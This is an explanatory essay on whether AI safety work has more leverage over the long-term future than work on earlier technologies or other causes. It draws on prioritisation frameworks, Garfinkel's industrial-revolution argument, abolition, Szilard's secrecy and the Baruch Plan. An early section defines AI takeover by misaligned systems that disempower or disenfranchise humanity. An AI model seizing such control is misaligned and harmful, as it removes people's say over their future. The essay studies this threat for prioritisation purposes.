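# Does AI safety work have more leverage over the future than work on earlier technologies or other causes?

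## What does it mean for work on a technology to have leverage?

Leverage over the future is the expected lasting change in how well the future goes per unit of extra work or money. The idea comes from people who compare causes to decide where effort does the most good, and much of their argument is now about artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing disasters, competes for money and talent with work on problems such as pandemics, poverty and the treatment of farm animals. Its supporters often claim it has unusual leverage because they think a researcher or donor today can affect the next thousand or even million years in a way that nobody could have by working on the steam engine.

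Whether AI will matter a great deal is less disputed than how much leverage work on it has. A feature in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025) said AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, though it expected the full economic effect to take time. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, wrote that if AI ends up replacing human labour in most domains, the closest parallels in world history are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. But AI's importance doesn't by itself show that it is a very good thing to work on, because a technology can remake the world while leaving everyone alive at the time without a way to choose how. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, suspected that an Englishman of 1780 was in this position. He sets three conditions, and a technology can be enormously important without meeting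 any of them: its outcome could go more than one way, that outcome will last far into the future, and people can foresee whether the lasting effects will be good or bad.

### The terms of the debate

Most people who argue about this are either members of the effective altruism movement or critics of it. The movement's introduction, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes effective altruism as both a philosophy of using reason and evidence to find the most effective ways to help and a network of people who act on the results. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* dates the name to 2012, when members of an organisation promoting donations and another giving career advice coined it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism.

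Cause prioritisation compares whole problems, such as malaria and nuclear war, before anyone chooses a charity or a job. The EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* argues that this is worthwhile because how people use their resources can matter even more than how much they have.

The comparison changes a lot for anyone who accepts longtermism, roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Politicians who call for long-term thinking usually mean decades, or at most a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism* that longtermists take seriously the idea that the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or millions of years away. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

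One such risk is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's wishes, whether or not humans survive. The usual fear is of misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes takeover from two related worries, that a group of people might use AI to seize power and that AI might make the world too complicated for anyone to steer. He also distinguishes between AI systems controlling what people do, depriving them of the means to build decent lives, and leaving them with no say in how civilisation develops. He calls the last of these disenfranchisement. It bears most directly on the long-term future, and it could in principle happen to people who are otherwise comfortable.

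The last concept is lock-in. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Some feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The world can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its government might go on changing for centuries, but the moment that determined which country became dominant could still have settled a great deal. The definition is imprecise because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable".

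### Significance, persistence and contingency

Garfinkel's conditions are hard to apply. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) offer a way to quantify something close to them. They start with a feature of the world, F, which can be anything that adds or subtracts value, such as a headache, the QWERTY keyboard or the existence of human civilisation. They then ask how much of F's value to credit to an event or action, E.

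Let V be the total value that F contributes if E happens, and T the length of time for which F lasts if E happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that E makes to those two quantities, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The definitions are:

Sig = ΔV / ΔT

Per = T

Con = ΔT / T

Significance (Sig) is the value F adds per unit of time, averaged over the extra time that E brings about. Persistence (Per) is how long F lasts. Contingency (Con) is the share of that duration that depends on E. Multiply the three and the durations cancel:

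Sig × Per × Con = (ΔV / ΔT) × T × (ΔT / T) = ΔV

So the product is the total difference the event makes to the value of F.

Simple examples help distinguish significance, persistence and contingency. In the blog post *Visualizations of the significance*, Jakob (2022) imagines Oslo choosing between flu vaccines for everyone and snow sculptures in the parks. The benefits of both end by spring, so the vaccines are better because of their greater significance. Stone sculptures might be uglier than snow ones and still do more good in total, because they persist. Farming illustrates contingency. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers in any one place therefore deserve little credit for the fact that humanity farms at all.

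MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a feature that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The feature would be present in the second and third periods anyway, but an event makes it present in all four. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2, since two of the four periods depend on the event. Those two periods, the first and the last, are worth 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is their average, 9/2. The product, 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9, equals the total value of the extra periods. The decomposition is useful when nobody can calculate that total directly but someone can roughly estimate each factor, and when the options differ by so many orders of magnitude that rough estimates are enough.

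Because real choices involve uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues replace V and T with their expected values, EV and ET, which are probability-weighted averages over the possible outcomes. Significance becomes ΔEV / ΔET, persistence ET, and contingency ΔET / ET. A one-in-ten chance of a state that lasts 50 years, for example, counts as five expected years. They warn that it is generally wrong to estimate average significance, persistence and contingency separately and then multiply them, because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

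The expected-value version also accounts for Garfinkel's demand for foresight. If an action is sure to have a huge and permanent effect, but is as likely to make the future better by some amount as to make it worse by the same amount, its ΔEV is zero.

Contingency deserves particular attention with technology, because so much work on a technology merely brings forward what was coming anyway. Ord draws humanity's future as a curve, with value per year on one axis and time on the other, and measures the worth of any change as the area between the old curve and the new one. If all of progress arrives δt years early, he calculates, the gain is roughly

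(v_τ − v₀) × δt

where v₀ is value per year now and v_τ is value per year at the end of humanity's future, a date he takes to be fixed. The length of the future, τ, appears nowhere as a multiplier. A permanent improvement of δv units a year, by contrast, is worth δv × τ. Put some invented numbers in. If life on Earth is worth 1 unit a year today and will be worth 3 at the end, then bringing all progress forward by a year adds about 2 units, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. A permanent gain of only 0.001 units a year adds 1 unit over a thousand years and 1,000 units over a million.

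Speeding up progress can even do harm on this accounting. If humanity's own technology brings about its end, and advancing progress by a year also brings that end a year closer, the net effect in Ord's simplest model is the loss of one year at today's level of value. Someone who hastens a great invention may therefore have much less leverage than the invention's importance suggests, and much less than someone who changes how it turns out.

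### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Knowing how good a change would be does not tell a donor how much of it a dollar buys. For that, effective altruists use a second framework, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, first proposed. It rates a problem by its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. In the quantitative form that Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it, the value of a little extra work is

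dEV/dW = (dEV/dX) × (dX/%dW) × (1/W)

EV is now the expected value of the world as a whole, W is the amount of work or money already going into the problem, and X measures progress on it. For malaria, X might be the percentage of deaths prevented, and for AI takeover, it might be the drop in its probability, in percentage points. A "d" marks a small change, so dEV/dW on the left is the extra expected value per extra unit of work. %dW is the proportional change in work, dW/W.

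On the right-hand side, dEV/dX is importance, or how much value a bit of progress adds. The middle term, dX/%dW, is tractability, or how much progress a given proportional increase in work brings. 1/W is neglectedness, which is high when few people are working on the problem. As with the first framework, the intermediate quantities cancel.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes tractability as the fraction of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources going into it. As an invented example, suppose that a complete solution is worth a million units, that each 1% increase in work solves another 0.1% of the problem, and that the world already spends $100 million on it. Tractability is then 0.1, and an extra dollar yields 1,000,000 × 0.1 / 100,000,000 = 0.001 units. If the world already spent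 $1 billion and nothing else differed, an extra dollar would yield a tenth as much.

Whether it is fair to hold the rest fixed depends on how returns diminish. The standard assumption is that progress grows with the logarithm of work, so each doubling of work achieves the same amount. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that, under this assumption, doubling the effort on a problem that already receives $1 billion costs another $1 billion, while the same proportional progress on a $10 billion problem costs another $10 billion. But progress may instead rise in proportion to work. In that case, MacAskill and colleagues note, tractability as defined above grows with W and cancels out neglectedness, so the next dollar is as well spent on a crowded problem as on a neglected one. 80,000 Hours also warns that the answer depends on where one draws a problem's borders.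 "Malaria" will look better than "global health" because it is a promising part of it, and people can exploit this to make a favourite cause look good.

The two frameworks connect through the importance term. Progress on a problem affects many features of the world, and where the values of those features add up, importance is the sum of Sig × Per × Con for each feature. Forethought argues that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilisation. On this view, the significance of AI takeover is the difference in value each year between that civilisation and a human one.

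### Two senses of "leverage"

Confusingly, the 2022 paper has its own use for the word "leverage", and it is a narrower one. Write W₀ for the total work that it would take to solve a problem and X₀ for the value of X that counts as a full solution. Then X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job. MacAskill and colleagues apply the word to the ratio of progress at the current margin to that average:

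(dX/dW) / (X₀/W₀)

If a problem needs a total of 1,000 researcher-years, the average researcher-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next one would solve 0.5%, leverage in this sense is the ratio of the two, or 5, which means some relatively easy progress is still available. If every researcher-year contributes the same amount, the ratio is 1, no matter how many people already work on the problem.

This ratio leaves out how much the problem matters and how long a solution lasts, so a campaign to fill the potholes in one town might score very well on it. Garfinkel uses the word more broadly. The question of whether AI safety is special is about leverage in that broader sense, meaning the expected lasting change in how well the future goes per unit of extra work or money.

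### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two projects cost the same. Each aims to produce a change that would not otherwise happen and that is worth 1 unit of value a year for as long as it lasts. The first project has a 10% chance of success, and its change lasts 50 years. The second has a 0.001% (1 in 100,000) chance, and its change lasts a million years.

| Project | Chance of success | How long the change lasts | Expected value |
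|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50 years | 5 units |
| Second | 0.001% | 1,000,000 years | 10 units |
| Second, if the change fades sooner | 0.001% | 1,000 years | 0.01 units |

The long shot wins by a factor of two if its effects last a million years, loses by a factor of 500 if they last a thousand, and breaks even at 500,000. The probability affects the result just as much, and halving it in the million-year case would produce a tie. But the plausible range for persistence is often far wider than the range for the probability, since hardly anyone can say with confidence whether a change made today in institutions or values would last for a century or for millions of years.

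Suppose instead that the second project's good state has a 50% chance of coming about anyway, and that the project raises this to 50.001%. Expected duration is now 500,010 years, of which the project accounts for ten, so contingency is about 0.00002. Significance is still 1, and the product is still 10 units. This describes much AI safety work more naturally, because that work aims to shift the odds of an outcome that many other people will also affect. A critic who says that such work has a tiny chance of mattering may therefore be describing the same situation as one who says that its results are barely contingent on it.

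Forethought responds to a common objection to longtermism, that over long enough periods the effects of anything people do now will "wash out". Tarsney (2023) models this in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he compares $1 million spent on public health in poor countries, which buys an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with $1 million spent on pandemic-prevention research in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe. Later events could cancel the benefit of the research. For example, humanity might survive this century because of it and then perish in the next from an unrelated cause. If such events have a constant small chance of happening each year, a benefit lasts on average for one divided by that chance, in years. For the second project in the table to beat the first, the yearly chance of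 cancellation has to stay below one in 500,000.

Nobody knows that it will, and uncertainty about the figure can raise the project's expected value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the second project's change would last a thousand years and a 1% chance that it would last a billion. Its expected value rises to about 100 units, twenty times that of the first project, and nearly all of it comes from the one-in-ten-million chance that the project succeeds and the change lasts a billion years. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and is content to act on odds like these. For someone unwilling to act on such odds, the case may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

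## Could anyone have steered the industrial revolution?

Garfinkel opened his 2018 talk with an argument for working on AI that he found intuitively appealing. It has three premises. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on the present alone. Technology will probably make the distant future very different from today, just as it has made today very different from a thousand years ago. AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause especially large changes. The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to gain leverage over the future.

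Garfinkel largely accepts the premises but rejects the inference. The premises are about how big a change will be, while the conclusion is about how much one more person or dollar can alter it. Similar premises would have held for steam power in 1780, since industry transformed the lives of nearly everyone born afterwards, yet Garfinkel doubts that his Englishman could have done much to alter that change. He has the same doubt about people in the early days of electricity, steel and the wheel. In MacAskill and colleagues' terms, the premises support a high estimate of significance and perhaps of persistence, but they are not evidence about contingency.

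The Englishman in the thought experiment has the advantage of knowing that industry is coming and will matter enormously, but he still has no obvious way to use that knowledge.

Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were well ahead of most other causes, because they had plausible routes to a long-term impact and he knew of no cause that offered high assurance of one. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people were then working in these fields with the very long term in mind.

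### What an altruist of 1750 might have tried

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Howie Lempel asked Garfinkel what an effective altruist of the industrial revolution would have done. Garfinkel, whose scenario was set in 1750, said he hadn't thought much about it, but suggested the altruist could have tried to speed up economic growth, spread the new technology faster, or influence which country took the lead.

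Speeding up growth does fairly well on foresight, since an altruist in 1750 might reasonably have guessed that more productive workshops would make people better off. Garfinkel thinks the industrial revolution was probably positive, given its links to higher living standards and democracy. Speeding up growth does worse on duration, as Ord's accounting showed. Advancing everything by a decade would have done a great deal of good, but it would have left today's world ten years further along the same course. Garfinkel mentioned that some people think faster growth also has good long-run effects. If they are right, the leverage comes from whatever else growth changes, such as political institutions, and the altruist would have had to know what that was.

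Spreading technology faster runs into the same limit unless it also changes who has power over whom, which it might have done. Industrialising first gave England a period of extreme dominance over the rest of Europe and especially over Asia, and an earlier spread of steam engines could have made that dominance smaller or shorter. But nobody in 1750 had a good way to tell whether several equally strong industrial powers would mean fewer conquests or bigger wars.

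Favouring one country looks like the most plausible way someone could have changed the course of the industrial revolution. But Garfinkel wondered whether existing institutions had more or less determined the result, so that even a large organisation couldn't have changed it. England's position had also faded considerably two hundred years later.

The foresight condition is even harder to meet. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. After 1815, British diplomatic and military pressure pushed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to give up their slave trades. If Brown is right, British dominance had at least one enormous good effect. But in 1750 Britain's slave trade was booming and no movement opposed it, so an altruist who hated slavery would have had good reason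 to hope that Britain would not become dominant.

People can also be too early to influence a technology. Garfinkel imagines an ancient Greek who has noticed that some eels give electric shocks but can't influence electrification in the nineteenth century. However, someone who starts early has less competition and may be able to frame an issue before it becomes political. When Lempel asked for a case where people had shaped a technology a decade or more ahead, the best example they could find was genetic engineering in the 1970s.

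### Competition and drift

Farming is a harder case than industry because it brought many harms worth preventing. Garfinkel associates the shift to agriculture with more hierarchy and autocracy, sharper divisions between men's and women's roles, more slavery, more disease and lower living standards. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred to keep hunting and gathering. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a written question session later in 2020, Garfinkel gave two reasons why people could not steer away from farming.

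Competition is one obstacle to steering such a change. The world of 10,000 BC contained many separate communities with different interests and little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises. If a practice gives any group an advantage, some group will eventually adopt it, and its neighbours must then copy it or lose influence. A band that foresaw every harm of farming and refused to plant anything would mainly have lost influence to bands that farmed.

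The other is drift. Norms and institutions change over generations even when nothing is pushing them to, and they changed more easily before writing. A few religious and philosophical traditions have lasted a couple of thousand years in altered form, but Garfinkel knows of no formal political institution that has stayed largely intact for more than a few thousand years. So even if some early farmers had agreed on wise rules for village life, their descendants would probably have lost them.

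Industry was fully subject to competition. A king who banned the steam engine would have given his neighbours an advantage. The same pressure worked within countries, as the decline of the landed aristocracy shows. In 1750 landowners held most of the capital in nearly every European society and dominated its politics. Over one or two centuries they became minor players or lost their power altogether, through revolution in some countries and peacefully in others. This happened even though factories, canals and railways needed vast amounts of capital, which had put landowners in a good position to own the new economy. Countries where they kept control tended to industrialise less and fall behind.

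Landowners faced several obstacles. Much of the new wealth came from kinds of capital they knew little about. A manufacturer could start with a small loan and one mill, then reinvest the profits. Landlords also competed with each other, so they could not charge a factory owner everything a site was worth to him. Their share of the country's wealth could fall even while they grew richer. Suppose, for illustration, that a class starts with 80% of a country's wealth, and that its holdings grow by 1% a year while the country's total grows by 2%. Its share falls to about 30% after a century and about 11% after two, although by then the class is seven times richer than at the start.

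The aristocrats could not control industrialization even with so much money, land and political power, which suggests that a lone altruist would have had poor prospects. But the aristocrats needed to keep their share of a growing economy, which is a more demanding goal than changing one institution that then survived, and that might have been all an altruist needed to do.

Drift was also a weaker obstacle by 1780, because people had printing and written constitutions. Garfinkel himself mentions the US Constitution, drafted in 1787, whose separation of powers still exists and which other countries have imitated. He thinks the founders would probably be horrified by how powerful the presidency has become but pleased that the separate branches remain. He makes a similar guess about Confucius and modern China. He contrasts these cases with ancient Egypt, which was dominant for thousands of years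 but whose culture has little influence on the world now. He suggests that states have something like a half-life. If a political institution's half-life were 200 years, it would have a one in 32 chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting two thousand.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how AI develops. Garfinkel agreed with a commenter's suggestion that the analogy with farming and industry gets worse the faster AI progresses, because a group that got far enough ahead might escape competition and build its values permanently into machines.

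### Do institutions leave lasting marks?

A few famous examples, such as Confucianism, don't show how often past choices have lasting effects. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing places with different histories, though their standard for "lasting" is modest. *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a Broadstreet blog post about a review of this research, counts effects that operate over a decade or more and explain differences between places.

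Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ethnic groups lost more people to the slave trades are less trusting today. In *Persistence: A critical review*, Sevilla (2021) re-examined their paper and six others on how events or values in the distant past affect later generations. He describes a three-stage gold standard for such research. Researchers first check whether a historical exposure, such as slave raiding, predicts an outcome today after controlling for other differences. They then look for a natural experiment, in which something close to chance made some places more exposed than others. Finally, they compare the children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different places. Any remaining difference is more likely to have come through the family than through local laws or schools.

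Pooling the results, Sevilla found that a one standard deviation difference in the historical exposure goes with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the studies that try to isolate cause and effect, the figure is about 0.11. With a single explanatory variable, those numbers would correspond to roughly 8% and 1% of the variance in the outcome. He calls the evidence moderate and says nobody knows whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow. In a less formal write-up, he answered the question of whether people can influence the values of their distant descendants with a "very disappointing maybe". The Forethought Foundation funded the work, which helped MacAskill decide whether to rely on persistence research in a book.

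Even that may overstate what this literature shows. The economist Morgan Kelly (2019) points out in *The standard errors of persistence* that places near each other tend to be alike, so a hundred villages in two valleys may contain little more information than two villages would. A researcher who treats all hundred as separate will be far too confident, and any two things that both vary smoothly across a map will seem related. Kelly tested this by generating random maps in which nearby places had similar values and substituting them for the historical variable in 27 published studies. In most of those studies, the regression commonly fitted better with the random map than with the real history. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable could still "explain" it with high statistical significance.

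*Understanding Persistence*, Kelly's follow-up on 25 studies, applied three basic checks against trends across space. Estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. The original results had looked suspiciously strong. Kelly notes that 14 of the 25 studies reported findings that chance alone should produce less than once in a thousand tries, and six reported findings that it should produce less than once in ten million. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) applied a newer method to 30 studies and found that few approached significance.

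This does not prove that history has no lasting effects, because a real effect can be impossible to distinguish from noise in the existing data. Some criticism also goes too far. Sevilla originally doubted Nunn and Wantchekon's result because of an objection from Kelly that excluded respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria as outliers. After a reader pointed out that these respondents made up about a quarter of the sample, Sevilla decided that excluding them was unfair and trusted the paper more. But checking individual papers cannot correct for selection in which findings get published. Abad and Maurer (2021) observe in *History never really says goodbye* that it is extremely hard to publish a finding that a major historical event had no effect centuries later.

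Even if the studies are right, they give little reason to think that Garfinkel's altruist could have steered the industrial revolution. If slave traders caused mistrust that lasted for centuries, they neither intended nor foresaw it. Differences between places are also weak evidence that anyone changed the course of the world as a whole.

### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

Abolition is a better test, because people brought it about on purpose. Slavery had been normal for most of recorded history. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and slavery is now illegal everywhere, though it still exists. If abolition might easily not have happened, some people who lived at the same time as Garfinkel's Englishman did have a great deal of leverage.

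MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the campaign against slavery could have failed. His account draws heavily on Brown's *Moral Capital*, as the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023). Brown observes that people had long found slavery troubling but did nothing about it until politics changed. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, colonists blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which made it useful to treat slavery as somebody's fault. The loss of the colonies then led some of Britain's elite to ask what had gone wrong with the empire. Quakers and Anglican evangelicals took up the cause, partly for reasons of their own, and Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, made it his life's work.

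In an interview published in 2023, Brown told Wiblin that the end of slavery was "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth century. He also said that industrial development seems less surprising in retrospect than the challenge to slavery. This suggests that a technology's arrival may be much less contingent than the moral and political changes around it.

Eric Williams made the classic case on the other side in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. Wyman-McCarthy writes that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, while the claim about ideology lasted longer. The historian Seymour Drescher called the 1807 ban on the slave trade "econocide", or economic suicide, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Brown knows of no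 case in the Americas where slaveholders abandoned slavery because it had stopped paying.

Another objection is that abolitionism and industry arose at the same time and in the same country, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they were unconnected. Brown concedes that historians have not settled how the two are linked. He is much more skeptical that people turn against slavery as they get richer and better educated, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. Most specialists seem to agree with him. According to Wyman-McCarthy, nearly all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

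Some critics of MacAskill dispute his account of who ended slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that he dwells on moral campaigners and passes over revolution, war and the buying out of slaveowners. He never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. Abolition could still have been contingent, but if rebellions and armies were mainly responsible for ending slavery, a pamphleteer or donor in London had less influence than MacAskill's account suggests.

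Nobody can settle the question by experiment, because abolition spread around the world in a single wave, whereas farming began independently in several places that can be compared. Brown says his view cannot be proved or disproved. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he is more cautious, saying that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, without calling it unlikely.

He thinks the improbable step was the appearance of a movement at all. Once it existed, he told Wiblin, some legislative attack on slavery became far more likely, because campaigners could keep trying until the politics favoured them. Their chances came with a short-lived ministry in 1806 and the Reform Act of 1832, neither of which came about because of slavery. So an extra campaigner probably had much more leverage in 1787 than in 1830.

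The abolitionist movement's effect on the long run depends on what would have happened without it. Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Suppose that without the movement Britain would have abolished slavery in 1950 instead of 1833, and that abolition lasts ten thousand years. The movement then accounts for 117 of those years, so its contingency, the share of that time due to the movement, is just over 1%. Sparing several generations from slavery is an immense achievement, but it affects the very long run only if slavery could otherwise have survived indefinitely, or if its end set off other changes that might never have come. Brown thinks that the campaign made a women's rights movement more likely, but that women would have moved towards greater equality without it.

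### Contingency without foresight

Even if history could have gone differently, it doesn't follow that anybody could have known how to change it. Brown believes that small differences can have large effects. If Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, he says, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but it would have developed differently. Yet nobody in 1766 could have known that protecting this particular child would matter. The more history depends on accidents of this kind, the more contingent it is, but the harder it is for anyone to use that contingency to change its course deliberately.

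The abolitionists' forecasts were poor. Most expected that ending the slave trade would put slavery into steady decline, but it did not. They went on to call for a register of slaves, then milder treatment, then gradual and finally immediate emancipation. Some also argued that free labour might be better for the economy, while slaveholders replied that nothing would get done without slavery. Brown told Wiblin that the slaveholders were largely right. In the late nineteenth century, European powers used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa.

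But the abolitionists were right that ending slavery would be good, and they could know this without forecasting everything else well. Garfinkel's foresight condition does not require people to know how they will bring about a lasting effect, or even that they will probably succeed.

One real altruist of 1750 did choose well. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, devoted himself to turning other Quakers against it. He could not have known that a revolution in America would create an opportunity for abolition, or that Quakers would do much of the organising, and it is hard to say how much of what followed depended on him. But he could see that a specific practice was doing terrible harm and could be confident that the world would be better without it, whereas someone who wanted industrialisation to "go well" had no target as clear.

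## What happened when scientists tried to steer nuclear and genetic technology early?

Some physicists in the 1930s and biologists in the 1970s could name a particular disaster that their own research might cause, and they tried to prevent it. Nobody in 1780 could have named such a disaster for steam power, so nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are closer comparisons for AI than steam or farming. Katja Grace studied a case from each field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether two well-known success stories were true.

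### Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in England in 1933. He reasoned that if a neutron hitting an atom could release two neutrons, those could release four, and so on, and the energy might make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any in existence. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

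Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts that the leading British physicists were unimpressed. They had reason to be, because Szilard's idea depended on a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody knew to exist, and he wanted to start by testing the wrong elements. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, makes both points in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) and calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

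In January 1939, Szilard learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium. In New York, he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

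In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris a full plan. Scientists would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

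The French refused to join the pact. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A news release had also wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their discovery. Weart thinks the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American instead of two refugees. On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments.

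Szilard kept trying to keep fission research secret, and he had more success after the war began. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could help sustain a chain reaction in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it did. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy with Szilard at length, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement.

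Withholding Fermi's carbon figure may have mattered most. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, concludes more cautiously that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The two judgements are compatible, since Szilard may have reduced a serious risk that would not have materialised anyway.

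Szilard's campaign could also have hurt the Allies. Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project owed little to the letter about atomic bombs that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The main push came in 1941 from British scientists, whose government had started looking into uranium after the French publication. If Joliot-Curie had not published, the Allied bomb might have come later too.

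Any advantage from keeping these particular facts secret lasted a few years at most. In August 1945 the American government published a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, and this helped the Soviet project. The institutions of secrecy lasted much longer. Wellerstein traces the later military secrecy back through Breit's committee to Szilard's self-censorship. The planners of that military secrecy had expected it to end soon after the war.

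Szilard could not have known that a measurement of carbon would be important, but he did not need to know this to justify secrecy. Secrecy might keep a bomb from Hitler if one was possible, and would only delay some physicists' papers if it was not.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Some of the people who worked on the bomb also foresaw an arms race. In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control. That September the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace what happened to these warnings in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, to draw lessons for AI and other technologies.

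The most detailed American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, came largely from a panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants among different countries so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of the process.

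Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, presented a changed version on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. He wanted to discuss enforcement only afterwards, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

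Baruch made some poor choices, such as fighting over a veto that would hardly have mattered once a country broke the treaty. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and call its failure "overdetermined". Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years.

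Verification was also a problem, because inspectors with enough access to assure Washington that the Soviets had no secret bomb programme would have learned where to attack Soviet facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

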